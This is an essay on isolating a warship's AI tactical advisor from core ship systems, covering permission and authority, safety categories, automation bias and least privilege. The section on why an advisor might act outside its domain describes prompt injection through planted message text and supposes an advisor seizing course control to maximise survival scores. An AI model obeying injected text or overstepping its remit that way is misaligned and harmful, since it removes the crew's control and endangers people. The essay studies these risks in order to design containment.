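# Containing a shipboard tactical AI: keeping an advisory system away from core ship systems

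## The tactical advisor and the ship systems it must not reach

A tactical advisor is an AI program aboard a warship that interprets the tactical situation and advises the crew, for example on which radar contacts are threats, how to respond to them and where to steer. Navies and their suppliers in France, the United States and Turkey are building or testing such programs. The crew is meant to decide and act, but computers run the ship's rudders, engines and launchers, and they exchange data with the computers on which the advisor runs. Whether the program can only advise therefore depends on how engineers connect these computers.

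Suppose a frigate is passing through a strait at night, and its radar shows two small craft closing from port at 35 knots. The advisor ranks them as the most urgent threat and recommends turning 40 degrees to starboard to open the distance. From the bridge, the officer of the watch can see fishing boats to starboard that the radar has not separated from the waves, so she holds her course and slows down. The arrangement has worked because a person was able to decline poor advice based on incomplete data. If the installers had let the advisor write its recommended courses straight into the autopilot to save the crew some typing, and the autopilot was engaged, the same recommendation would have turned the ship into the fishing boats.

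The core ship systems to protect are steering, propulsion, electrical power, damage control (fighting fire and flooding), navigation and weapon release. Most of them depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as engines, valves and rudders. A wrong value in these computers can close a valve or swing a rudder, and restoring a file does not undo the physical effect.

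A permission is access that someone has given a program directly, such as read access to a data feed. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The advisor needed the ship's heading and speed to work out the turn in the strait, so the rule allows it to read them. The rule forbids it from writing to the autopilot, since a line on a screen is enough to deliver a recommendation.

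### The main groups of computers

The combat system gathers what the sensors detect and directs the weapons. Its central part is the combat management system, software that turns sensor readings into tracks, which are running estimates of each contact's position, course and speed, and helps the crew assign weapons to them. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes the American version, Aegis, as a weapon control system that includes sensors and control elements. The Turkish equivalent, ADVENT, covers target identification, the order of engagements and the assignment of weapons, according to Army Recognition.

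Navigation computers determine where the ship is and how it is moving. According to Shephard's *iXblue navigation system for French frigates*, five 4,000-ton French frigates have an inertial unit that supplies position, heading, roll, pitch and speed, and a second unit that collects and correlates the sensor data and distributes the result. The combat system needs this data because a radar measures a contact's bearing from the bow, and the true bearing is that angle plus the ship's heading. For example, a contact 40 degrees to starboard of a ship heading 090 has a true bearing of 130. If the heading is wrong by one degree, a contact 20 nautical miles away appears about 650 metres from its real position.

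Machinery control is operational technology in the strict sense. It reads sensors on engines, generators and pumps and sends commands to that equipment. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (an XO is a ship's second-in-command), John Babick, a retired US naval officer who now works for the AI vendor EdgeRunner, notes that propulsion, electrical and auxiliary plants produce continuous streams of data that crews mostly ignore. The combat side also has uses for machinery data. A laser weapon, for instance, draws on the ship's generators, so its operators need to know how much power there is to spare.

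Communications systems carry tracks, orders and messages to and from other ships and the shore. France is renewing its fleet-wide internet-protocol network under a contract worth up to 480 million euros over ten years. Airbus (2025) presents this as a step towards "collaborative naval combat", in which ships fight as one networked group.

The core ship systems span more than one of these groups. Weapon release belongs to the combat system, which is also where an advisor is most likely to run. Isolating the combat system as a whole would protect the engines but would not separate the advisor from the launchers. The advisor must also read from navigation constantly but never write to it. Any scheme of network zones has to account for both problems.

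### Advisors in development and at sea

In the United States, Rebellion Defense is developing Iris, which filters a warship's sensor data for potential targets and predicts how they will behave. It sits on top of existing infrastructure and helps sailors spot and track targets and assign weapons to them, according to Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking*. The company was tailoring it to two combat systems, Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System, and planned to test prototypes on two ships in 2026. Public confirmation of those tests is hard to find. A company statement on Business Wire adds "adaptive planning" to the outputs and describes a modular design in line with the Navy's work on an Integrated Combat System. These descriptions don't establish what Iris can reach. "On top of existing infrastructure" could equally describe a program that only reads Aegis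 tracks or one that can place a weapon assignment in the queue for an operator to confirm.

The US Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren has designed a narrower aid to improve the response time and accuracy of sailors who operate laser weapons, including HELIOS, a laser of more than 60 kilowatts intended to defeat drones and small boats (Scott, in *NSWC Dahlgren develops decision aid for high-energy laser fire control*). Sailors worked with a simulated version while researchers collected data on the time from detection to kill, the share of targets neutralised, workload, usability and the sailors' trust in the aid. These measures suit a tool for people but don't show whether the aid could fire the laser, and Scott does not report what data it reads or what it can access.

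The Turkish company HAVELSAN showed ADVENT-AI in Istanbul in May 2026. It is an added layer on the ADVENT combat management system that analyses operational data in real time. Naval News' *HAVELSAN Unveils ADVENT-AI Combat Management System at SAHA 2026* (2026) lists functions for the demonstration that include spotting anomalous tracks, classifying surface contacts under jamming, generating the tactical picture and predicting the effect of naval gunfire. It also lists navigation support and "platform safety", which come close to core ship systems. HAVELSAN insists in its press release that AI supports the operator rather than replacing them, but this describes the AI's role and leaves open which connections the software has.

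HAVELSAN has been building MAIN, its general AI platform, into ADVENT. Naval Today's *Havelsan enhances ADVENT CMS with AI technology* reports that MAIN can run on closed networks and offers role-based access control. This normally means that each user gets permissions according to their job. It controls who may use the assistant, which is a separate matter from what the assistant may do to the rest of the ship. According to Naval Technology, MAIN started as a maintenance assistant and passed a first laboratory test in that role, and the company then planned to extend it to threat identification, navigation safety and real-time recommendations to commanders. A program whose duties grow like this will need its permissions reviewed at each step, because those chosen for a maintenance assistant were not chosen for a system that advises commanders.

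France has the most experience at sea. Its navy puts a "data hub" (*data hub embarqué*) on ships that were not designed for AI. The first went to the frigate *Provence*, where it stored and compared data from the combat system, optical sensors, electronic-warfare equipment and intelligence feeds. Shephard reports that watch teams could then resolve ambiguous situations that the older combat system had difficulty interpreting. Six platforms of the carrier group carried hubs during the 2025 deployment. Cols bleus' *L'Hebdomadaire n° 7* (2026) reports that the amphibious ship *Tonnerre* sailed for a large exercise in February 2026 with a hub aboard and a naval reservist embarked for a month to use and develop it.

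Cols bleus' *La stratégie SIGNAL appliquée au combat aéromaritime* (2025) illustrates the intended outputs with a scenario in which AI predicts the paths of missiles and aircraft, proposes responses and recommends the best action, for example striking a target before it becomes a threat. The scenario is not a record of a trial. The best public evidence on access to ship systems is a diagram in the French Navy's AI strategy, *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (Marine nationale, 2025). The diagram shows a ship of 2024 with separate data stores for its own digital infrastructure, the combat management system and the command information system. For 2024 to 2030, it shows a hub with AI services in place of the command information system, beside the other two. The Navy does not specify whether anything can travel from the hub back into those two.

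Public sources cover what these advisors produce fairly well, what they read less evenly, and what they can reach hardly at all. Navies have obvious reasons to keep wiring diagrams secret, and this secrecy isn't evidence that the wiring is careless, but it does mean that outsiders can't check.

### The imagined frigate

No navy publishes enough detail about a real ship, so the example from here on is an imagined frigate, based on what navies and manufacturers have described. Its main servers are in two computer rooms, each able to take over from the other, much as Naval Group describes its current French frigate in *[FDI] Smart, Sharp and Rational* (2026). The combat management system and the tactical advisor both run in these rooms, with the advisor on its own server.

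The advisor reads radar tracks, ship-identification broadcasts, own-ship status and message traffic. The radar tracks come from the combat management system. Ship-identification broadcasts are open radio messages in which merchant ships give their name, position and course. Own-ship status covers heading and speed from the navigation unit, available engine power from machinery control, and remaining ammunition. Message traffic is text from other ships and from headquarters.

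The tactical advisor produces three outputs, all shown on a display in the operations room. The threat ranking lists contacts in order of urgency. The recommended manoeuvre gives a course, a speed and a time to begin. The engagement schedule pairs weapons with contacts and gives each pair a time. For example, it might propose firing a missile at the first craft in 40 seconds and the gun at the second once that craft is within four miles. A tactical officer decides on the schedule, and the officer of the watch gives any order to the helm.

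Machinery control must have some connection to the advisor's server to report engine power. The designers meant that connection for reading, but it may also be able to carry orders back to machinery control, depending on how it was built and configured.

### Why an advisor might act outside its domain

The most ordinary reason is a software fault. The advisor on the imagined frigate might send a recommended course to the wrong network address, so that it reaches the autopilot instead of the display. Even mature naval software has faults. DOT&E notes that operational testing of Aegis continues to raise concerns about software stability and hardware reliability in the display system and the SPY-1 radar. Those are conventional programs that have been in use for decades. Machine learning adds another kind of failure, in which the code runs as written but the answer is wrong. Babick gives the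 example of a maintenance model that learned from peacetime steaming and then makes dangerously inaccurate recommendations in combat, when the crew drives the engines much harder. Such an error stays within the advisor's domain as long as the output is only advice, but it can affect the engines if the output has a route to them.

An enemy can also manipulate the input. Much of what an advisor reads comes from outside the ship, and anyone with a transmitter can send some of it. Thales (2026) warns that open sources such as aircraft position broadcasts are easy to falsify, and it sells AI modules that check them for abnormal behaviour. Ship-identification broadcasts are also open, so the warning about falsification applies to the frigate. Satellite navigation is vulnerable too, and Thales cites widespread jamming as a reason for giving French ships inertial systems that need no outside signal.

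A program can catch some of these tricks. Rebellion's chief executive told Defense One that Iris, for example, should flag a supposed oil tanker moving faster than any tanker ever has. But an enemy who knows the rule will send a false tanker at a believable speed. Text is even harder to screen. ADVENT's planned AI functions draw on large language models, according to Naval Technology, and such a model takes in instructions and information as one stream of words, so a sentence planted in an incoming message may work as a command. The harm depends on the advisor's permissions. If the advisor can only write to a display, the planted sentence leads to a strange recommendation, but if it can also control the helm, the sentence could turn the ship.

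A third possibility is that the advisor exceeds its remit while pursuing its task, even without a bug or an enemy. Suppose its makers trained it to keep the ship out of missile range and scored it in simulation on how often the ship survived. Turning at once would score better than recommending a turn and waiting 20 seconds for an officer. If the program can itself issue a command that changes the ship's course, using that command is a better solution to the problem its makers set. It could do this without wanting control. No public report describes a naval advisor doing this, and an advisor that only computes rankings by a fixed procedure could hardly do it. The concern comes from more general AI agents, some of which have gone outside the limits of their assignment in tests while working towards their assigned goal. How far it applies to a ship depends on how much freedom the makers give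 the advisor to choose its own steps.

The last of the four is faulty integration, which is what happened in the strait. The advisor works as designed, but the installers connect it wrongly. On the imagined frigate, a contractor might set up the engine data feed with a maintenance account because one was available, even though that account can change settings as well as read them. Nothing goes wrong that day, but the advisor keeps the ability to change settings, and could later use it because of a fault, a planted message or an ambitious plan.

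Public accounts of warships include no confirmed case of this either, but the conditions for it are easy to find. The Marine nationale wants teams that can turn a sailor's request into working software within days and adapt decision aids during a mission. The reservist aboard *Tonnerre* is an early example. Such quick changes are clearly useful, but each one gives someone a chance to connect more than the task needs.

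The four cases have different remedies. Better testing reduces faults, cross-checking reduces deception, different training might keep an advisor closer to its remit, and careful inspection finds the wrong account. But in every case, harm to steering, power or weapons requires a route from the advisor to that system. Removing the route protects the ship even when nobody has foreseen the cause, though it doesn't help when an officer follows bad advice.

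### Speed and distance

Navies argue for closer integration mainly because it saves time. Acting US Navy Secretary Hung Cao's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" fleet and faster decisions. Cao says US naval forces defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies in the preceding year. The strategy also orders a council that will approve in advance how wartime rules on data sharing and AI deployment may change, with a deadline in the last quarter of 2026 (DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*).

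French planners add an argument about knowledge. Marine nationale wants to end the "closed silos" in which each system keeps its own data, and it gives a good example of what they cost: one reading from a piece of machinery may warn of a breakdown, may be the first sign of a cyberattack, and may help to explain the tactical situation when combined with other data. An advisor cut off from the machinery would miss all of that. (The strategy's abbreviation "OT" refers to real-time combat systems, so its "OT/IT continuum" is a plan for combat data and does not propose to connect the rudder.)

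Industry is also moving toward closer integration. Thales tells customers that AI is not "plug and play" and that engineers must integrate it deeply with a host system and adapt that system to it. Thales has announced that the shipbuilder Naval Group has taken a 20 per cent stake in the French arm of Thales's AI unit to bring such work into naval systems.

Some programs let AI do more than advise. The AI in Thales's minehunting system is designed to steer uncrewed boats, adjusting their course in real time. Shephard's *DASA doles out funding for Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021) reported on British research into AI agents that would work alongside sailors on functions such as managing power and propulsion. The project was meant to show AI applications reaching collective decisions "with and without human operator judgement". This was early research for ships of the 2030s, but it shows that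 no general principle bars AI from the engine room, so keeping a tactical advisor out is a choice about that particular program and its job.

Safety engineers want the advisor kept away from the steering system because they must account for everything that can influence that system, AI or not, before declaring it safe. If the advisor can influence steering, they have to examine the advisor too, and repeat the examination for each new version. That is impractical when the advisor changes every few days and the steering system's safety case took months. Babick reaches a similar position from the point of view of the bridge. He asks for onboard AI that is bounded, runs without outside connections and does not destabilise the ship's networks, and he wants the crew to treat it as an addition they can do without. He works for a company that sells AI for use without a network, so he has an interest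 in part of that list, though the demand for stable networks would also constrain his employer.

Even Babick, however, wants software that connects the combat department's maintenance trends with anomalies in power generation. This integration only requires reading data, so it is compatible with keeping an advisor away from core ship systems. Distinguishing the data an advisor may receive from the orders it may send eases much of the dispute. For example, the frigate's advisor can receive the status of every generator without being able to switch any of them off.

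A human takes seconds to decide to act, while in the French scenario aircraft, frigates, submarines and drones already synchronise their actions automatically. Marine nationale expects sailors to supervise largely automated processes between 2030 and 2035. Its diagram for ships after 2030 replaces the separate boxes with one digital core that serves the armed ship, command and engagement. Such a ship may have no cable to cut between the advisor and the launchers, and any separation will have to exist in the core's software.

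## What "advisory" means and when advice becomes control

A supplier who calls a program advisory usually means that it has no connection through which it could move the rudder or fire a missile. A captain may take the word to mean that the program cannot cause the ship to turn. On the imagined frigate, the captain can be wrong even when the supplier is right, because the officer of the watch may turn the ship whenever the program recommends it. This difference already exists wherever sailors act on what a screen shows them, but it will matter more on the kind of ship the French Navy plans for after 2030, with one digital core for everything.

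### Permission and authority

Computer scientist Mark Miller works on capability security, a way of building software in which a program can act on an object only if it holds a reference to it. He distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority, which is every effect the program can cause, including through others. His thesis defined both terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions based on a small model programming language.

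Suppose the frigate's advisor has permission only to write text to a display. The display program has permission to send a course to the autopilot when an officer presses "accept". For convenience, a programmer later changes the display program to accept on the officer's behalf if nobody responds within ten seconds. The advisor can now turn the ship even though its own permissions haven't changed, so an inspector who reads only those permissions will miss the problem.

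In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to analyses of access control that look only at the access graph, a map of which programs have access to what. Such analyses had led theorists to claim they had proven that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as revocation (taking access back) and confinement (keeping a program from passing on what it has). If the map is not enough, an engineer also has to look at what the programs between the advisor and the ship's systems do. For example, a display program that can only draw text stops anything the advisor sends from going further, even if the map shows a line from the display to the autopilot.

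Drossopoulou and colleagues distinguish what a program can cause now from what it could cause eventually. They also distinguish topological bounds, which assume that anything the connections allow may happen, from behavioural bounds, which also take account of how each program along the way behaves. A topological bound is nearly useless on a warship. The advisor connects to the display, the display to the officer and the officer to the helm, so under that bound the advisor can do anything the officer can. A useful bound has to account for how each link in that chain behaves.

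An engineer can get that answer for the display program by reading its code, but only observation can establish how often officers follow the advisor. Miller's framework concerns programs, so extending it to people requires this different kind of evidence. An officer also differs from a confused deputy, a program led into misusing its wide permissions, because she can check a recommendation by looking out of the window. The advisor has little authority over the helm if officers reliably refuse bad recommendations, but if they accept nearly everything, it has almost as much as the autopilot, and no change to its permissions will reduce that.

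### A ladder of advice

Advice comes in degrees. For the two small craft in the strait, the advisor can show their course and speed, rank them above the other contacts, or recommend a turn of 40 degrees to starboard. It can also fill in the helm order so that the officer only has to press a key, or start the turn in ten seconds unless she cancels it. Only the last two involve a connection to the autopilot, and only the last can move the ship without further human action.

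The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, offers a way to grade these steps. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), amends the 2012 text. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that edition F would follow if the responsible council approved it.

Safety engineers normally rate a hazard by its severity and its probability. Past records cannot tell them how likely a new piece of software is to fail, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over equipment. There are five software control categories:

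- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and there is no assured way to detect an error and intervene before the harm.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls such equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. The category also covers software that only displays information, if the operator must respond to it immediately with a predetermined action.
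- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases there are several independent safeguards for each hazard.
- Category 4, influential: the software supplies safety-related information for the operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it.
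- Category 5, no safety impact.

The standard does not list tactical advisors, so the placement below is an interpretation of its definitions. A naval safety board might grade a particular program differently.

| Step | On the frigate | Category | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing data | Course and speed of the two craft | 4 | 3 if the crew needs the data to avoid a collision or a hit |
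| Ranking | The craft go to the top of the threat list | 4 | 3 if the list determines which contacts the crew deals with in time |
| Recommending | "Turn 40 degrees to starboard" | 3 | 2 if the officer has time only to comply |
| Pre-filling an order | The course is in the autopilot, awaiting a keypress | 3 | 2 if no independent safeguard would catch a wrong course |
| Acting unless vetoed | The ship turns in ten seconds unless the officer cancels | 2 | 1 if nobody could detect the error and cancel in time |

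Two safety specialists at US Navy weapons laboratories, Nagy and Sivapragasam, rule out category 4, "influential", for the most serious cases, although it seems to suit an advisor. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), they write that category 3 is the safest one available when software provides safety-critical information and a failure could lead to a catastrophic hazard. Under the standard, a catastrophic mishap includes any death or a loss of 10 million dollars or more. Much of what a tactical advisor does in a fight would meet those conditions.

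Software that only displays a message can fall into category 2, along with software that operates machinery directly, if the operator has to react to the message at once. The standard therefore already classifies software by something close to what Miller calls authority, and a supplier can't get an advisor into a lower category just by pointing out that it has no write access.

The grade determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do. For a catastrophic hazard, category 4 software needs in-depth safety testing and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. Category 3 adds an analysis of the design, and categories 1 and 2 add an analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam point out that code analysis is likely to be impossible for machine learning, because current methods cannot analyse a trained model the way they analyse ordinary code, and testing every combination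 of inputs takes too long even for small systems. So when a navy replaces "press to accept" with "press to cancel", it may change only a few lines in the display program, but the required analysis goes from difficult to one that nobody knows how to finish. The navy can still go ahead under the standard. Unfinished work at that level counts as a high risk, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk.

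A program is advisory if nothing happens until a person acts, and that person has both the time and some independent grounds to refuse. By this test, a program that acts unless vetoed is never advisory. The four steps below it can also fail, depending on the circumstances. In the strait, the officer had time to think and could see the fishing boats that the radar had missed. In fog, she would have had only the radar, which was also the program's source, and the same recommendation from the same program would have been much closer to an order. A supplier therefore can't certify a program as advisory in all circumstances.

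Even showing data means choosing what to leave out. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting in the American Aegis system called Drop-Track, which automatically removes contacts from the operator's display if they match criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. If the frigate's advisor did this job and mistook one of the small craft for a wave, the officer would have no recommendation to refuse. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. A confirmation key protects only against what they call errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong direction from the automation.

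### When a weapon rule reads the label

The definition is harder to apply when the advisor's output goes to another program as well as to people. Suppose the advisor is allowed to write only a contact's identity (friend, unknown or hostile) into the combat management system. This seems modest because the label changes the colour of a symbol on a screen, sailors have always argued about such labels, and the advisor has no access to the launchers.

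Aegis also has settings that crews can switch on in advance. Kahn and colleagues describe two. In Auto SM, the system identifies threatening targets and notifies the operators, who then engage manually. In Auto-Special, the system fires without any human action at threats that meet set parameters, though an operator can halt the engagement. Kahn and colleagues do not list those parameters. Suppose the imagined frigate uses three: the contact is within a certain range, approaching above a certain speed, and identified as hostile. A helicopter on its way to a nearby oil platform may already meet the conditions on range and speed. If the advisor then labels it hostile, the frigate launches a missile.

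The advisor was only permitted to write a label in a database, but while the rule is on, that permission gives it authority to fire. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a briefing from a Pentagon information centre, calls for engineers to look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Here, writing the label is a control action. Under MIL-STD-882E, the advisor would fall in software control category 2 if an independent safeguard had time to stop the launch, and in category 1 if none did.

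The advisor can also go from advice to control during the day, with no change to its software or permissions. While the engagement rule is off, the advisor's label is only advice to a tactical officer. When someone switches the rule on because an attack seems likely, the advisor becomes part of the weapon control loop. Tests done with the rule off don't cover this configuration. The remedy is to keep the advisor's opinion in a separate field that the rule cannot read, and to let only a sailor set the identity that the rule uses.

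This remedy puts a person back between the advisor and the missile. But if the sailor copies the advisor's label every time, the same launch happens a few seconds later. The remedy's effectiveness depends on how crews under pressure respond to a machine's assessments.

### What crews do with a machine's judgement

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, which was consistent with an attack. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

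On this account, the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust their machines more, though people sometimes cite the case as a warning against trusting machines. The case is evidence about the lowest step of the ladder. The right data was available and nobody had automated the decision, but under extreme stress the crew acted on a picture that the data contradicted. Aegis did not give them an explicit recommendation, so we can learn little from the case about how a crew would treat one. An advisor that had announced "climbing, probably civilian" might have saved the airliner, which is a serious argument for having such a program aboard.

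The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype display for the commanding officer and the tactical officer, and compared experienced command teams with and without it in simulated air-defence scenarios. The display included the evidence for and against each explanation of what a contact was doing. The researchers reported that teams with the display picked out more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The experiments involved a small number of teams and measured whether a good aid improves performance, so they did not establish how often an officer would follow an aid that was wrong.

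The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show the opposite failure from Vincennes. Patriot is the US Army's air-defence missile system, and Kahn and colleagues consider its automatic functions closely comparable to those of Aegis. During the invasion of Iraq it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a soldier had to confirm the engagement before it could fire, and the soldier confirmed a target that the system had misidentified.

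On paper that is category 3, a command that a person must complete. In practice the confirmation added very little. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and an operating philosophy that did not suit the mission. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default mode, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues conclude that operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. They contrast this with the Navy, where several qualified sailors work to identify a contact and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

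The comparison suggests that training and staffing affect an advisor's authority as much as the software does, because two services with similar machines got different behaviour from their operators. But it covers only a handful of accidents, with different enemies and fifteen years between them. The Navy's habits could also cause errors without an advisor. A 1991 training manual told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer an electronic identification query and, if time was short, to assume it was an enemy. Under that rule, a contact could be labelled hostile because its radio had failed.

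An experiment can measure how often people follow a machine. Accidents can't show this, because nobody counts the times people followed it and nothing went wrong. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds and then ten scored ones, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and the aircraft's features partly or fully obscured. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still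 in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have contradicted people in about half of those rounds. If few people dropped an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it contradicted them.

With AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A navy that gives sailors a short introductory course might therefore make them more likely to switch, by moving them from the first group to the middle one. Harder images raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points in the AI rounds. Describing the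 source as extensively tested raised it by almost 2 points, whether or not the advice was correct.

These figures don't transfer directly to an operations room. The participants were members of the public who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason than a trained radar operator to prefer their own judgement. But they chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the frigate's officers see the advisor's ranking as soon as they look at the screen and may never form a separate view. The participants also didn't believe that a missile was on its way. The experiment counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the 23% measures influence, not error.

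A more recent essay, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that over-reliance, more than autonomy itself, is the main danger in military AI. Public experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI gives naval crews wrong advice are hard to find. The Dahlgren trials of a decision aid for laser weapons measured sailors' trust and workload, but a safety engineer would most want to know how often a trained tactical officer with 20 seconds to decide accepts a false recommendation, because that figure is needed to judge how much authority an advisor has through its crew.

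### An alarm that is usually wrong

A crew needs to know how often an alarm is right to judge how far to trust it, and that rate is easy to misjudge. Suppose 1 in 200 contacts around the frigate is hostile. The advisor flags 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the advisor classifies 95% of contacts correctly.

Over a long deployment, the ship meets 20,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile. The advisor flags 95 of the hostile contacts. It also flags 5% of the 19,900 harmless ones, such as fishing boats, ferries and airliners, which produces 995 false alarms. Although the advisor performs exactly as advertised, only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

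The chance that a given contact is hostile is 0.5% before the alarm and about 9% after it, so the alarm is still a very good guide to where the crew should look next. But a 9% chance is far too low to justify shooting. If the imagined frigate's engagement rule used the advisor's label, all 995 false alarms would meet its identity condition, and only the range and speed conditions could prevent a missile launch against those vessels and aircraft.

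For half the alarms to be right, the advisor would have to flag no more than about 0.5% of harmless contacts, a tenfold improvement. The share of alarms that are right also depends heavily on where the ship is. In a battle where 1 contact in 10 is hostile, the original advisor's alarms are right 68% of the time, so a crew that learned to dismiss them in peacetime would be wrong to do so there. Training in a combat simulator probably encourages the opposite mistake, trusting the alarm far too much on a quiet patrol, because an exercise with 199 fishing boats for every attacker would be tedious.

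### Three replies and their cost in time

Designers have three common responses to these problems: show the crew the evidence, require an independent check, and train the crew without the aid. The first two take time during the fight. The craft in the strait close at 35 knots, or 18 metres per second, so every ten seconds of checking brings them 180 metres nearer. They come within range of the frigate's gun at four nautical miles, just under seven minutes from the ship.

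Showing the evidence means displaying the reasons for the recommendation alongside it, for example that the craft have turned towards the ship twice and have not answered a radio call. The TADMUS prototype took this approach. If reading such a panel takes ten seconds (an assumed figure, since published measurements are scarce), the officer has ample time to read it when facing small boats. But if the advisor chooses which evidence to show and has misread the situation, it will tend to select facts that fit its misreading. It is safer for the display to take the raw values, such as a contact's altitude over the past minute, directly from the combat management system. Even then, a crew under stress can have the correct altitude in front of it and report the opposite, as happened on Vincennes.

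An independent check can do much more. In the base-rate example, suppose a second method of identification has the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the advisor, and its errors are independent of the advisor's. When both flag a contact, the chance that it is hostile rises from 9% to about 64%. A third such method would raise it to 97%. But requiring two methods to agree means the ship misses more real threats, because both will flag only about 90% of hostile contacts. These figures also assume that the methods fail independently. If the second method is another program reading the same radar track, a faulty track will cause errors in both, and their agreement will add little.

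A sailor with a camera is a better second method against boats. If she takes 30 seconds to point the camera and get a usable picture, the boats come 540 metres closer, which is acceptable at four miles but much less so at one. Sending an aircraft to look, as the 1991 manual advised, takes minutes. A quicker check is to have the operator record her own identification before the advisor's label appears, as participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did in at most 10 seconds. This makes the operator form a separate view, although nearly half of the disagreements in the experiment may still have ended with the participant giving way.

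Training without the aid takes hours of practice beforehand but doesn't hinder the crew during an engagement. Kahn and colleagues describe a related problem in aviation. Automation has made flying much safer, but it gives pilots fewer chances to fly the aircraft themselves in difficult conditions, so they may be out of practice when the automation fails. They discuss the crash of Air France 447, in which the autopilot shut off after inconsistent speed readings and the crew then stalled the aircraft. A frigate's crew could switch the advisor off for one watch in four and have the tactical officer build the threat list by hand. During those watches, the crew would probably be slower to notice a real threat.

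The benefit of this training is uncertain. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were only about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each additional practice question they had answered correctly. Five practice rounds are a poor model of years at sea, but the small effect is a reason not to base the whole safety case on training. MIL-STD-882E likewise ranks procedures and training last in its order of preference, below removing the hazard through design, adding engineered safeguards and fitting warning devices. For catastrophic or critical hazards, it advises against relying on procedures and training alone.

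Against boats, a crew could combine all three and still have minutes to spare. Navies have automatic engagement rules because a sea-skimming missile leaves much less time. When a threat arrives faster than anyone can check an identification, asking an officer to confirm or veto it adds little human control. The crew does better to choose beforehand which facts the rule may use. A rule that uses only measured range, speed and heading can react as fast as one that also uses the advisor's label, and the advisor then has no part in the launch.

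## Permissions: what the advisor may read, write and request

An engagement rule that ignores the advisor's label protects the launchers only if the advisor cannot change the range, speed and heading that the rule uses. The ship needs a mechanism that enforces this restriction, in addition to a design document that states it. Computer scientists worked out the main ways of enforcing such restrictions in the 1970s, for large computers that many people shared. They wanted to stop users from reaching other people's files, whereas the frigate's designers want to stop a program from reaching equipment. Most of the theory still applies, with a few exceptions that matter at sea.

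### Refusing by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list least privilege among eight design principles. They value it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations. If the ship makes an unexplained turn and only three programs can write to the autopilot, engineers have to examine those three rather than everything on the network.

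A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is that designers should list what a program may do and refuse the rest. Suppose the frigate's installers instead give the advisor a list of prohibited systems, containing the autopilot, throttles and launchers. If a shipyard later fits a bow thruster and nobody updates the list, the advisor can push the bow sideways. A list of permitted systems would have kept the thruster out of reach from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder add that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something useful, so somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

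Wrongly refusing access to a file is usually safe, but wrongly refusing an officer's helm order in a narrow channel could put the ship aground. Refusing access by default therefore suits the advisor and other programs, but the crew also needs a way to steer that no permission list can block, such as local controls at the steering gear.

The third relevant principle is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. On the frigate, the autopilot might check a program's identity only when the program connects, then accept its messages for the rest of the watch. If the officer withdrew that program's permission an hour later, the autopilot would still accept messages over the open connection.

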